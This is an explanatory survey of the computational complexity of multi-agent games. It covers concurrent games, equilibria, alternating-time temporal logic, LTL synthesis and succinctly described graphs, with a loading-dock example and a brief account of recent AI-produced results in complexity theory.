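# The computational complexity of checking agents' strategies: realizability, coalition ability and equilibrium in multi-agent systems

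## Games, strategies and complexity classes

In a multi-agent system, what happens depends on the choices of several decision-makers, or agents. Examples include bidding programs in an online auction and robots that share a warehouse. The agents often act for different owners, so their goals may differ. Computer scientists model such systems as games and ask questions about them that a program could, at least in principle, answer. Computational complexity theory classifies these questions by how much time and memory a program needs to answer them.

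The subject has three central questions. *Realizability* is the question of whether strategies with some required property exist, and logicians have studied versions of it since 1957. *Coalition ability* concerns whether a group can force an outcome whatever everyone else does. *Strategy checking*, which many papers call verification, is the problem of deciding whether given strategies form an equilibrium, a combination from which no agent has reason to depart alone. For realizability, the computer receives only a game and must decide whether an infinite space of strategies contains suitable ones. For some ways of writing down a game, strategy checking is no easier than this, even though the computer also receives the strategies.

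### The concurrent game

Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026), in *Modeling Concurrent Multi-Agent Systems*, build a game from these ingredients:

- a finite set V of states, one of which, v₀, is the initial state;
- k agents;
- for each agent i, a set Aᵢ of at least two actions;
- for each agent i, a goal Gᵢ, which is a set of states;
- a transition function τ, which takes a state and a joint action (one action for each agent, all at the same moment) and returns the next state.

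Play starts in v₀. At each step, all agents choose their actions simultaneously (hence "concurrent") and τ determines the next state. This repeats forever. Agent i has a *reachability goal*, meaning that it succeeds if play enters a state in Gᵢ at least once, regardless of what happens later. Researchers often use richer goals, such as formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for stating what holds "always" or "eventually" in an infinite run. Rajasekaran and Vardi avoid temporal goals because reasoning about them is computationally demanding even without multiple agents, which can obscure the complexity added by the interaction between agents.

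A small example illustrates all the parts of a game. Two agents share a loading dock, and in each round each chooses *go* or *wait*. The game has four states: *free*, *served 1*, *served 2* and *clash*. Play starts in *free*. The transitions from *free* are as follows.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| go | wait | served 1 |
| wait | go | served 2 |
| go | go | clash |
| wait | wait | free |

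The other three states are final, meaning that the system stays there whatever the agents do. Agent 1's goal is the set {served 1} and agent 2's is {served 2}. The full transition function is a table with 16 rows, one for each combination of the four states and four joint actions. An *explicit description* of a game lists every state and every transition in this way.

A *strategy* is a rule that gives an agent's next action from the sequence of states so far. There are infinitely many such sequences, so a computer cannot take a strategy as a plain list. The usual representation is a *transducer*, a finite-state machine that reads states and outputs actions. It has a finite set S of internal states, one of which is the starting state; an update function from S × V to S; and an output function from S to Aᵢ. For example, three internal states are enough for the strategy "wait in the first round,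 then always go". When the machine first reads *free*, it moves from its starting state to a second state, whose output is *wait*. Whatever system state it reads next, it moves to a third state, whose output is *go*, and stays there. The machine's only memory is its internal state, so waiting a hundred rounds requires more internal states.

A *strategy profile* assigns one strategy to each agent. Because the transducers and transitions are deterministic, a profile produces exactly one infinite run, its *outcome* (Rajasekaran and Vardi call it the primary trace). W is the set of winners, the agents whose goals the outcome satisfies.

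### What the agents can force, and where they settle

Agent 1 cannot force the dock to serve it. To do so, it would need a single strategy that leads to *served 1* against every strategy of agent 2. But agent 2 can go in the first round. If agent 1 goes too, they clash, and if agent 1 waits, the dock serves agent 2. By always waiting, agent 1 can guarantee on its own that no clash happens, and by going at once it can guarantee that the dock never serves agent 2. As a coalition, the two agents can bring about any of the three final states.

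That definition requires a single strategy that works whatever the other agents do. Suppose two agents each pick heads or tails once, agent 1 wants the picks to match, and agent 2 wants them to differ. For each pick by agent 2, agent 1 has a matching pick, but no single pick matches both, so agent 1 cannot force a match. Agent 2 cannot force a mismatch either. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a language for stating what a coalition can force.

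Equilibrium is a weaker requirement. A *Nash equilibrium* is a strategy profile in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. If each agent either reaches its goal or misses it, the winners have nothing left to gain, so the condition concerns only the losers. In Rajasekaran and Vardi's formulation, a profile π, with W the set of agents that win under it, is a Nash equilibrium if every agent outside W still loses whenever it alone changes its strategy. A *W-equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which exactly the agents in W win. The realizability problem for equilibria is to decide, given a game and a set W, whether a W-equilibrium exists.

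*Rational Verification*, a survey by Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues, starts from a more general definition. Each agent ranks all possible runs, and a profile is an equilibrium if no agent can switch to a run that it ranks strictly higher. The survey then derives the ranking from a goal: an agent ranks run ρ₁ at least as high as run ρ₂ if ρ₁ satisfies the goal whenever ρ₂ does. With that ranking, the two definitions agree.

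In the dock example, a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when at least one agent goes in the first round. If both agents wait in that round, at most one of them can win later, because *served 1* and *served 2* are both final. An agent that loses could have gone in the first round, while the other was waiting, and the dock would have served it, so the profile is not an equilibrium. If agent 1 goes in the first round and agent 2 waits, agent 1 wins. Agent 2 can change the outcome only by going too, which causes a clash and still leaves it unserved. If both go, both lose, and neither gains by waiting instead, because the dock would then serve the other. The same argument applies with the agents swapped.

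An equilibrium exists for W = {1}, where agent 1 goes and agent 2 waits, and for W = {2}. One also exists for W = ∅, where both go and clash. None exists for W = {1, 2}, since no run reaches both served states. The run in which both agents wait forever is possible, but no equilibrium produces it.

The clash is an equilibrium because the goals are too coarse to distinguish a collision from losing the dock without one, so an agent that fails to get the dock is indifferent between the two. If each agent minded a clash more than losing, waiting would be the better reply to *go*, and the clash would no longer be an equilibrium. A modeller who writes down only "each agent wants the dock to serve it" has therefore assumed this indifference, possibly without noticing.

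*Rational verification* checks whether a property holds in some, or in every, equilibrium of a system. "No clash" holds in some equilibria of the dock but fails in one kind of equilibrium, so the answer depends on which of the two checks a designer needs. Abate and colleagues contrast this with ordinary verification, which considers every possible run. Their example is eBay, where every auction has a deadline and bidders wait until the last moment to bid, a habit known as sniping. An analysis that ignores what bidders want would include sniping among many other possible behaviours but give no reason to expect it.

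A game may also have no equilibrium whatever. In the heads-or-tails game somebody always loses, and the loser could have won by switching its pick, so every profile fails the test. (This holds for deterministic strategies, the kind in use here. Randomising would change the matter.)

### Input size, reductions and classes

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with n, the length of the input. For an explicit description of a game, n is roughly the size of the table. Each additional agent at least doubles the number of joint actions, so with k agents the table has at least 2ᵏ rows for every state. A dock with twenty agents would need over a million rows for the state *free* alone. An algorithm can therefore be polynomial in the size of the table but exponential in the number of agents, so whether a game problem counts as "easy" depends on how the game is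 written down.

Researchers compare the difficulty of problems using *reductions*. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an efficient translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. If B has a fast algorithm, then so does A, because we can translate any instance of A into an instance of B and solve that. Therefore, if A is hard, B is hard too.

Deciding whether the countries on a map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbours always differ reduces to deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable. The formula has three true-or-false variables for each country, one per colour. For each country it includes the condition "at least one of its three variables is true", and for each border and each colour it includes "the two neighbours do not both have this colour". A map with c countries and b borders yields 3c variables and c + 3b conditions.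 Some assignment satisfies all the conditions exactly when the map has a three-colouring. (If an assignment gives a country two colours, either will do.) Any program that decides whether formulas are satisfiable can therefore also be used to decide whether maps are three-colourable.

A problem is *hard* for a class of problems if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* for the class if it also belongs to the class. The table below lists the classes that matter for games, where "polynomial" means at most some fixed power of n and "exponential" means at most 2 raised to such a power.

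| Class | What membership means | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm answers in polynomial time | Finding a route on a road map |
| NP | Every yes-answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | A completed Sudoku grid |
| coNP | Every no-answer has such a proof | One counterexample to "this formula is always true" |
| PSPACE | An algorithm needs only polynomial memory, however long it runs | Trying every line of play in a game of n moves and erasing each before the next |
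| EXPTIME | An algorithm answers in exponential time | Filling in a table with one row for each setting of n switches |
| NEXPTIME | Every yes-answer has a proof of exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time | Checking a rulebook with one line for each setting of n switches |
| 2EXPTIME | An algorithm answers in time 2 to the power of an exponential | Filling in a table with one row for each *set* of settings of n switches |

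Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use Sudoku to explain NP to general readers. A solution may take long to find, but it is quick to check along the rows, columns and boxes. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group almost instantly by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a method for finding one that is significantly faster than trying all groups of 300. This problem, map colouring, satisfiability and tens of thousands of others all reduce to one another, so a fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for all.

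The definition of completeness for P uses translations that are more restricted than polynomial-time ones, typically those that need only logarithmic memory. A polynomial-time translation could solve a problem in P itself and write down a trivial instance with the same answer, which would make nearly every problem in P complete. P-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms, but experts doubt that parallel computers could speed them up dramatically.

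Small changes to a game can change its complexity class. Gasarch gives an example in *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book that is a sequel* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Deciding whether a player of *Super Mario Brothers* can get from a given position to a given level is NP-complete, but some versions of the problem are PSPACE-complete and others are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly on every input.

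### Which classes are known to differ

Each class in the chain P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME, NEXPTIME, 2EXPTIME contains the one before it. NP lies inside PSPACE because an algorithm can try all short proofs one at a time, reusing the same memory. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME because a machine with polynomial memory has only exponentially many configurations, and it loops forever if it repeats one. NEXPTIME lies inside 2EXPTIME because doubly exponential time is enough to try all the candidate proofs, of which there are doubly exponentially many. Like NP, coNP lies between P and PSPACE.

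P is strictly smaller than EXPTIME by the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. The proof constructs a problem that can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time. Let D be an algorithm that takes the text of a program as input, runs the program on that text for up to 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the text, and returns the opposite of the program's answer, or "no" if the program hasn't answered by then. D runs in exponential time. Suppose some polynomial-time program M always gave the same answers as D. Blank comments can be added to the text of M until it is long enough for M to finish within 2ⁿ steps. Given this text, D returns the opposite of M's answer, which contradicts the assumption that they always agree. So no polynomial-time program solves the problem that D solves. The same argument with a doubly exponential time limit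 separates EXPTIME from 2EXPTIME.

P is strictly contained in EXPTIME, so an EXPTIME-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. For NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems, the same conclusion depends on the unproven assumptions that P ≠ NP and P ≠ PSPACE, respectively. At least one of the containments in P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME must be strict, but nobody has proved which. P might even equal PSPACE, in which case it would also equal NP, since NP lies between them.

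AI systems settled some old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, so any list of open problems needs a date. P versus NP was still open as of 3 December 2026, according to Fortnow in Computational Complexity. In early October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, several of them in theoretical computer science. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) adds that the AI had solved under a tenth of the problems it received and that none of the results brought P versus NP closer to an answer.

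In late October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about satisfiability for formulas in which every condition mentions at most three variables. It held that every algorithm for this problem needs time 2^(cn) on n variables, for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm runs in time 2 to the power of a constant times n·log log n/√(log n), up to a polynomial factor. This is less than 2^(cn) for every positive c once n is large enough, but the gain grows very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant set to 1, the exponent for a million variables is still about 0.97n. The speed-up does not extend to the rest of NP, because the reductions from problems such as the travelling salesman problem create too many new variables. Many finer lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis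 have lost that support, though they may still be true. Completeness results are unaffected because they never depended on the hypothesis.

In November, OpenAI and Anthropic both proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The result shows that no polynomial-size circuit using only addition and multiplication computes the permanent, which is the determinant formula with every minus sign changed to a plus. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls it the year's most important result in the field so far, but explains why it does not settle whether P = NP. Algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation, so a proof about their limits need not extend to it. For example, a fast randomized test can determine whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero, whereas the matching test for logical circuits is NP-complete.

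Experts disagree about how soon P ≠ NP might be proved. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. The theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he now feels "that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". He was persuaded by another OpenAI result of the same week, a lower bound on the complexity of matrix multiplication, which he had never expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Fortnow bases his view on the techniques now available and Aaronson on how quickly new ones are arriving, so both could be reading the evidence correctly. Neither discusses P versus PSPACE, but a proof that P = PSPACE would also show that P = NP, whereas a proof that P ≠ PSPACE would separate two traditional classes, and Fortnow sees no technique for doing that in the new results.

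For games, this means that only some hardness results rule out polynomial-time algorithms unconditionally. Hardness results for EXPTIME and above do so whether or not P equals NP. If Aaronson is right, every NP-hardness and PSPACE-hardness result about equilibria will soon rule them out unconditionally too. If P turned out to equal NP, NP-complete problems would still be NP-complete, but they would have polynomial-time algorithms.

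### Hardness in the worst case

These statements all concern the worst case. If a problem is EXPTIME-complete, every correct algorithm for it exceeds any given polynomial time bound on infinitely many inputs. Those inputs may not include the ones someone cares about, and the dock is only one instance of a problem that can be very hard in its general form.

NP-complete problems are now often much easier in practice than in the worst case. A famous cartoon in a 1979 textbook shows an employee telling his boss that he cannot find an efficient algorithm, but neither can a crowd of famous experts. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), thinks this lesson has aged. Good solvers now handle many practical instances of satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem, so a proof of NP-completeness is a reason to try other approaches rather than give up. In Computational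 Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), he adds that people who do not look for hard instances will rarely meet one they cannot solve. He also points out that resolving P versus NP might not settle what can be solved in practice, since P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers that handle everything people actually want solved.

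It is less clear how far this optimism applies to games. It rests on decades of engineering for satisfiability and a few related problems, and equilibrium questions have received much less of that work. Encouragingly, Rajasekaran and Vardi report that the transition tables in existing tools for multi-agent systems, which are exponential in the worst case, do not reach that size in practical applications. This is because most real systems follow simpler rules than a table with an independent entry for every joint action.

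## Winning strategies against an adversary and for a coalition, 1957 to 2002

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed a problem about circuits that run forever. At each step, such a circuit receives input values and produces output values that can depend only on the inputs received so far. A specification defines which infinite sequences of inputs and outputs are acceptable. Church wanted a method that takes a specification and either constructs a circuit that satisfies it for every input sequence or establishes that no such circuit exists.

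Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* illustrates the problem with an arbiter, a circuit that controls two clients' access to a shared communication bus. A client sends a request signal when it needs the bus, and the arbiter replies with a grant signal. The specification requires that every request eventually receive a grant and that the arbiter never grant the bus to both clients at once. A circuit that ignores the requests and grants the bus to each client in turn meets this specification, though it may not be what the designer had in mind.

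A specification can be free of contradictions and still impossible to implement. Suppose the arbiter must give a grant now exactly when a request will arrive at the next step. Many sequences of inputs and outputs meet this condition, but no circuit can guarantee that it will be met, because the circuit would have to know its next input. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs*, says such specifications require clairvoyance and distinguishes them from specifications that contradict themselves.

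### Church's problem as a game

J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 by treating it as a game, an idea that *The Church Synthesis Problem with Parameters* (2007) credits to Robert McNaughton. In this game, the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. They alternate forever, and the system wins if the resulting sequence satisfies the specification. A circuit that solves Church's problem is a winning strategy for the system.

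Büchi and Landweber considered specifications in monadic second-order logic, whose formulas can refer to points in time and to sets of such points. They proved that for each specification exactly one of the players has a winning strategy, that an algorithm can determine which one, and that the winner needs only a finite-state machine. The last result makes the infinite search space manageable, since a strategy could in principle depend on the whole history in arbitrarily complicated ways. It also means that, for these specifications, considering only strategies written as transducers does not change which player can win.

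Their algorithm translates the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads an infinite sequence and accepts or rejects it. The players then play on the automaton's states, which requires the automaton to be deterministic. *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) describes McNaughton's 1966 proof that a deterministic automaton always exists as the crucial ingredient of the solution. Each negation in the formula can make the automaton exponentially larger, so nested negations can produce a tower of exponentials, and no tower of fixed height bounds the automaton's size for all formulas. Finkbeiner recounts that Larry Stockmeyer examined this translation in his 1974 thesis and called any attempt at an efficient algorithm "foredoomed".

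### Solving a reachability game backwards

Much of this complexity comes from the specification language. When the system only has to reach one of a given set of states, the game is easy to solve.

Take a finite graph in which every state belongs either to the system or to the environment. Whoever owns the current state chooses which outgoing edge to follow, and every state has at least one. The system wins if play ever enters a target set T. The following algorithm finds all states from which the system can force this:

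1. Let R be the target set T.
2. Find every system state with *at least one* edge into R and every environment state with *all* its edges into R. Add them all to R at the same time.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The table shows a graph with six states, in which t is the only target.

| State | Owner | Edges lead to | Joins R |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | system | t | at the start |
| r | system | p, t | in round 1 |
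| q | environment | r, t | in round 2 |
| p | system | q, s | in round 3 |
| s | environment | p, u | never |
| u | system | s, u | never |

In round 1 the algorithm adds r, because the system can move from there to t. It cannot add q yet, because the environment could move from q to r, which was not in R when the round began. In round 2 both edges from q lead into R, so the algorithm adds q. In round 3 it adds p, because p has an edge to q. The environment can still move from s to u, which has no edge into R, so the algorithm stops.

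The rounds also give the system a strategy, which is to move from each of its states in R to a state that joined earlier (from p to q, and from r to t). Every move then brings play at least one round closer to the target, whatever the environment does, so the system wins from p within three moves. Outside R, system states have no edges into R, and every environment state has at least one edge that stays outside. The environment can therefore keep play away from t forever by choosing those edges. So from each state one of the players has a winning strategy, and it depends only on the current state.

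An efficient implementation keeps a count of each environment state's edges that do not yet lead into R, and adds the state to R when the count reaches zero. It handles each edge once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the graph.

The problem is nevertheless P-complete. The proof reduces from the problem of deciding whether a circuit of AND and OR gates with fixed inputs outputs 1. This circuit problem is P-complete because a polynomial-size circuit can reproduce the run of any polynomial-time algorithm step by step, and it can do without NOT gates if it carries every signal together with its opposite. In the game, each OR gate becomes a system state and each AND gate an environment state, with edges to whatever feeds the gate. Inputs with value 1 become targets, and inputs with value 0 become states that lead only to themselves. The system wins from an OR gate if at least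 one move leads to a state from which it wins, and from an AND gate if every move does, so it wins from the output gate exactly when the circuit outputs 1. Finding a path in an ordinary graph, with no opponent, parallelises well, but adding an opponent makes the problem as hard to parallelise as any in P.

### Linear temporal logic and two exponentials

A specification usually demands more than reaching a state once. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) for describing how programs should behave over an infinite run. An LTL formula combines basic propositions, each true or false at every step, using "and", "or", "not" and two operators for time:

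- "next φ" is true at a step if φ is true at the following step;
- "φ until ψ" is true at a step if ψ is true then or later, and φ is true at every step before that.

"Eventually φ" abbreviates "true until φ", and "always φ" abbreviates "not eventually not φ". The arbiter's specification becomes "always not (grant 1 and grant 2)", together with "always (if request 1, then eventually grant 1)" and the same condition for client 2.

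In LTL realizability, the input is a formula whose propositions are divided between the environment and the system, and the question is whether the system has a strategy that makes the formula true against every environment. Some earlier work on program synthesis looked only for a run that satisfies the formula. Under that approach, "no request ever arrives" would be accepted as a specification for an arbiter, even though an arbiter has no control over requests. In *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989), Pnueli and Rosner treated the environment as an adversary. The resulting problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, and Pnueli traces its two exponentials to two steps in the construction.

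The algorithm first translates the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton. Each state is essentially a set of subformulas that the rest of the run must satisfy. A formula of length n has at most about n subformulas, so there are exponentially many such sets. The automaton may have several transitions for the same input, and it accepts a run if some choice of transitions passes through accepting states infinitely often.

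Such an automaton cannot serve directly as a game board, because it may have to make choices that depend on future moves. For example, every run satisfies the condition "either requests eventually stop, or they keep coming forever", so the system should win whatever it does. But a nondeterministic automaton for this condition may have to commit to one of the two cases, for instance by moving to a state that allows no further requests. If the system had to make this choice during play, the environment could wait for the commitment and then violate it, by sending another request in the first case or no more requests in the second.

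The second step is therefore to make the automaton deterministic. Shmuel Safra's construction of 1988 turns N states into at most 2^(O(N log N)), where O( ) omits a constant factor. Since N is already exponential in n, the result is doubly exponential in n. The new automaton has a more complicated acceptance condition, named after Michael Rabin, which uses pairs of sets of states (E, F). The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits E only finitely often and F infinitely often.

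A simple property may need only a small automaton. Finkbeiner gives a two-state automaton for "always (if request, then eventually grant)". Its states record whether a request is still waiting for a grant. In each round of the corresponding game, the system chooses an output, then the environment chooses an input, and the automaton moves accordingly. The system wins if play visits infinitely often the state in which no request is waiting. The system can win by granting at every step, because play then never leaves that state.

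The last step is to solve the game, which known algorithms do in time D^(O(k)), where D is the number of states and k is the number of pairs. Here D is 2^(2^(O(n))) and k is 2^(O(n)). Raising D to the power O(k) multiplies its exponent by another 2^(O(n)), so the total time is still doubly exponential, 2^(2^(O(n))). This grows very quickly with n. For example, 2^(2ⁿ) is about 4.3 billion for n = 5 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6.

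Many newer algorithms use parity games for this last step. Each state of a parity game has a number, and the system wins if the smallest number visited infinitely often is even. Older accounts give only exponential-time algorithms for these games, but quasipolynomial ones, with running times like n^(log n), have existed since 2017. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) gives another way to reach such a bound, by computing fixed points. These faster algorithms don't remove the double exponential from LTL realizability, because the size of the game is already doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

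No algorithm can avoid doubly exponential time in the worst case. One proof of this lower bound uses alternating machines, in which a friendly player makes some choices and a hostile player makes the others. With exponential memory, these machines solve exactly the problems in 2EXPTIME. The reduction produces a game in which the system writes out a run of the machine, one memory cell at a time, putting an n-bit address before each cell, which is enough to number 2ⁿ cells. The environment makes the hostile choices and may also challenge the cell just written. The formula requires a challenged cell to follow correctly from the cells around the same address in the previous snapshot of the memory. Because the challenge comes after the system has written the cell, a strategy that writes any cell incorrectly loses to some challenge. A formula of polynomial length can therefore enforce a correct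 run on an exponentially large memory.

### Checking a strategy that already exists

LTL model checking is the problem of deciding whether a given transducer for the system satisfies an LTL formula φ against every environment. The usual algorithm builds a nondeterministic automaton for "not φ", runs it alongside the transducer under all possible inputs, and searches for a reachable cycle that contains an accepting state. Such a cycle describes a run that violates φ.

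One bad run is enough to reject the strategy, and the search can try all the automaton's choices, so the algorithm does not need a deterministic automaton. This avoids one exponential blowup. The automaton for "not φ" still has exponentially many states, but the search can generate them as needed and keep only a few in memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, because a short formula can describe a correct run of a machine with polynomial memory. Successive snapshots of the memory are only polynomially far apart, so nested "next" operators can compare them without help from an opponent.

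Since PSPACE is strictly smaller than 2EXPTIME, checking a strategy for a single system facing an environment is provably easier than deciding whether one exists. This comparison makes checking look somewhat easier than it is, because the checker's input includes the strategy. A strategy produced by the synthesis algorithm tracks the state of the deterministic automaton, so it may have doubly exponentially many internal states, and just reading it could take as long as finding it.

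### What a coalition can force

With more than two agents, a designer may want to put the question of realizability to any group of them. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, which appeared in full in 2002 after a conference version in 1997, made the group part of the formula. A formula of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can take these forms:

- a proposition, such as "clash";
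- "not φ" or "φ or ψ", where φ and ψ are ATL formulas;
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ next φ, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ always φ, or ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ (φ until ψ), where A is a set of agents.

As in LTL, "eventually φ" abbreviates "true until φ". A formula that begins with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ is true in a state if the agents in A have strategies, one each, such that every run from that state in which they follow these strategies has the stated property. If A contains all the agents, the formula means that some run has the property. If A is empty, it means that every run does.

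In a turn-based game like the six-state example, either the coalition can force an outcome or the other agents can prevent it. When agents move simultaneously, sometimes neither side has a winning strategy, as in the heads-or-tails game.

The algorithm for ATL extends the backward search to simultaneous moves. It repeatedly computes Pre(A, R), the set of states in which the agents in A can choose their actions so that the next state lies in R whatever the others choose. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ eventually φ, R starts as the set of states where φ is true, and the algorithm adds Pre(A, R) to it until R stops growing. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ (φ until ψ), R starts as the set of states where ψ is true, and the algorithm adds only the states in Pre(A, R) where φ is true. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ always φ, R starts as the set of all states where φ is true, and the algorithm deletes states outside Pre(A, R) until R stops shrinking. The algorithm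 solves nested formulas from the innermost outwards, treating each solved formula as a new proposition.

Applied to the dock, the algorithm gives the following answers for the state *free*.

| Formula | Initial set R | What happens to *free* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ eventually served 1 | served 1 | Never joins: *go* may cause a clash, and *wait* may lead to *served 2* | false |
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ always not served 2 | free, served 1, clash | Stays: *go* leads to *served 1* or *clash* | true |
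| ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ eventually served 1 | served 1 | Joins: agent 1 goes and agent 2 waits | true |
| ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ eventually served 2 | served 2 | Joins: agent 2 goes and agent 1 waits | true |

Agent 1 can also prevent a clash by always waiting, but it cannot guarantee both that no clash occurs and that agent 2 is never served. To check the two conditions together, the algorithm starts with the set {free, served 1} and deletes *free*, because *go* may cause a clash and *wait* may let agent 2 be served. Two guarantees that a coalition can give separately may require incompatible strategies, so a designer who needs both has to check them in a single formula.

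For a game with m transitions and a formula of length ℓ, Alur and colleagues obtain a running time proportional to m·ℓ. They split each simultaneous move into two turns. The coalition picks its actions, an intermediate state records them, and then the other agents pick theirs. The resulting two-player graph has on the order of m states and edges, so the backward search takes linear time. The problem is P-complete, because turn-based reachability games are a special case.

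All of this assumes that the game is given as an explicit transition table. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008), in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, show that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can then compute a single application of Pre, so the sequential part of the work is applying it repeatedly. They also show that the polynomial bound no longer applies when formulas replace the table.

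ATL allows only one temporal operator after each coalition, while its extension ATL* allows any LTL-style objective there. For example, ATL* can express that agent a has a strategy ensuring that either requests eventually stop or grants keep coming forever. Model checking ATL* is 2EXPTIME-complete, like LTL realizability. Alur and colleagues prove the lower bound using a game in which two players alternately set the propositions to any values. An LTL formula is realizable exactly when the player in the system's role can force it in this game. Roni Rosner had proved realizability 2EXPTIME-hard even for a fixed number of propositions, so the game has constant size and the hardness comes entirely from the formula. If the formula has bounded length, the problem is P-complete again, but the known time bound is the size of the game raised to a power that grows exponentially with the length of the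 formula.

Much of the complexity of ATL* model checking comes from letting strategies depend on the history rather than only on the current state, a choice that makes no difference for ATL. According to a table in Malvone (2023), *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems*, the problem drops to PSPACE-complete if strategies depend only on the current state. Such a strategy is a list with one action per state, so an algorithm can try every list, reusing the same space, and check each by LTL model checking. Finding a strategy is then in the same complexity class as checking one. If agents have memory but cannot see the whole state, even ATL model checking becomes undecidable. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) implements ATL* model checking for agents with full information and memory by a reduction to parity games.

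### What a true coalition statement guarantees

If ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true, the designer of the agents in A can secure φ without knowing the other agents' goals. The others may be hostile, badly programmed or colluding, because the definition covers every action they could take. Alur and colleagues point out that a component that can force an outcome on its own can still do so as part of a larger system, whereas the existence of a run with that outcome does not guarantee this.

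The members of A must still follow the strategy, which is not a problem if one designer programs all of them. If they belong to different owners, the fact that they *could* jointly secure φ is weak evidence that they will. For example, agents 1 and 2 can together get agent 1 served at the dock, but only if agent 2 waits while agent 1 is served.

For smaller coalitions, too few useful statements are true. In another example from Alur and colleagues, a train that has to pass a gate can request entry, and a controller then grants the request, denies it or postpones the decision. Together the train and the controller can get the train through, and the controller alone can keep it out. The formula stating that the train alone can guarantee its entry is false because the controller might turn down every request, even though nobody would install such a controller.

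One remedy is to assume that the other agents act fairly. Under strong fairness, an agent who has an option available infinitely often also takes it infinitely often. If the controller is strongly fair about grants, the train can guarantee its entry by asking again after each refusal. Weak fairness covers only options that remain continuously available from some point on, and it does not help the train. Each refusal returns play to a state with no pending request, so the option to grant is never continuously available and the controller can keep refusing. Model checking ATL remains P-complete with weak fairness but becomes PSPACE-complete with strong fairness.

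Fairness conditions constrain how often an agent takes an option, but they don't represent its reasons. If agent 2 at the dock preferred losing to a clash and expected agent 1 to go, it would wait, and agent 1 could reasonably count on being served. Yet ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ eventually served 1 would still be false, because the transitions are unchanged and the formula's truth doesn't depend on what agent 2 wants.

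## Compact descriptions of a game and the cost of coalition questions, 1983 to 2008

The linear-time algorithm for ATL takes a table of transitions as input, and most of that table is repetition once there are more than a few agents. Suppose k agents share the loading dock, and a clash occurs whenever two or more go at once. This game has k + 2 states (*free*, *clash* and one served state for each agent) and 2ᵏ joint actions, so its table has (k + 2)·2ᵏ rows. The table has 16 rows for two agents and 23,068,672 for twenty. Of the 1,048,576 rows that start from *free* in the twenty-agent game, 1,048,555 lead to *clash*.

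A circuit can hold the same information in much less space. It processes the agents in order and keeps two bits, which record whether at least one agent goes and whether at least two go. For each agent, it uses one OR gate to update the first bit, and an AND gate and an OR gate to update the second. Exactly one agent goes if the first bit is 1 and the second is 0 at the end. Twenty agents need about sixty gates. Doubling the number of agents roughly doubles the size of the circuit but squares the number of joint actions.

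A *compact description* specifies a game through variables and formulas, programs or circuits. The ATL algorithm still works on such a game if it first writes out the table, but its running time is then exponential in the length of the description. Before ATL was defined, complexity theorists had already studied whether algorithms for ordinary graphs could do better by working directly on the circuit and exploiting the regularity that made the graph compressible.

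### Graphs described by circuits

A circuit with 2n inputs can describe a graph with 2ⁿ vertices. Each vertex has an n-bit name, and the circuit outputs 1 on a pair of names if there is an edge from the first vertex to the second. Galperin and Wigderson (1983), in *Succinct representations of graphs*, studied graph problems whose input is such a circuit. They found no nontrivial property that an algorithm could decide in polynomial time, and they proved that a large class of properties is NP-hard.

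Even checking whether a graph has any edges becomes hard when the graph is encoded succinctly. With an explicit list of edges, an algorithm only has to check whether the list is empty. *A Survey of the Complexity of Succinctly Encoded Problems* (2016) gives a short reduction from satisfiability. The reduction turns a circuit C into a graph in which one special vertex has an edge to vertex y exactly when C(y) = 1, and no other edges exist. The graph has an edge if and only if some input satisfies C.

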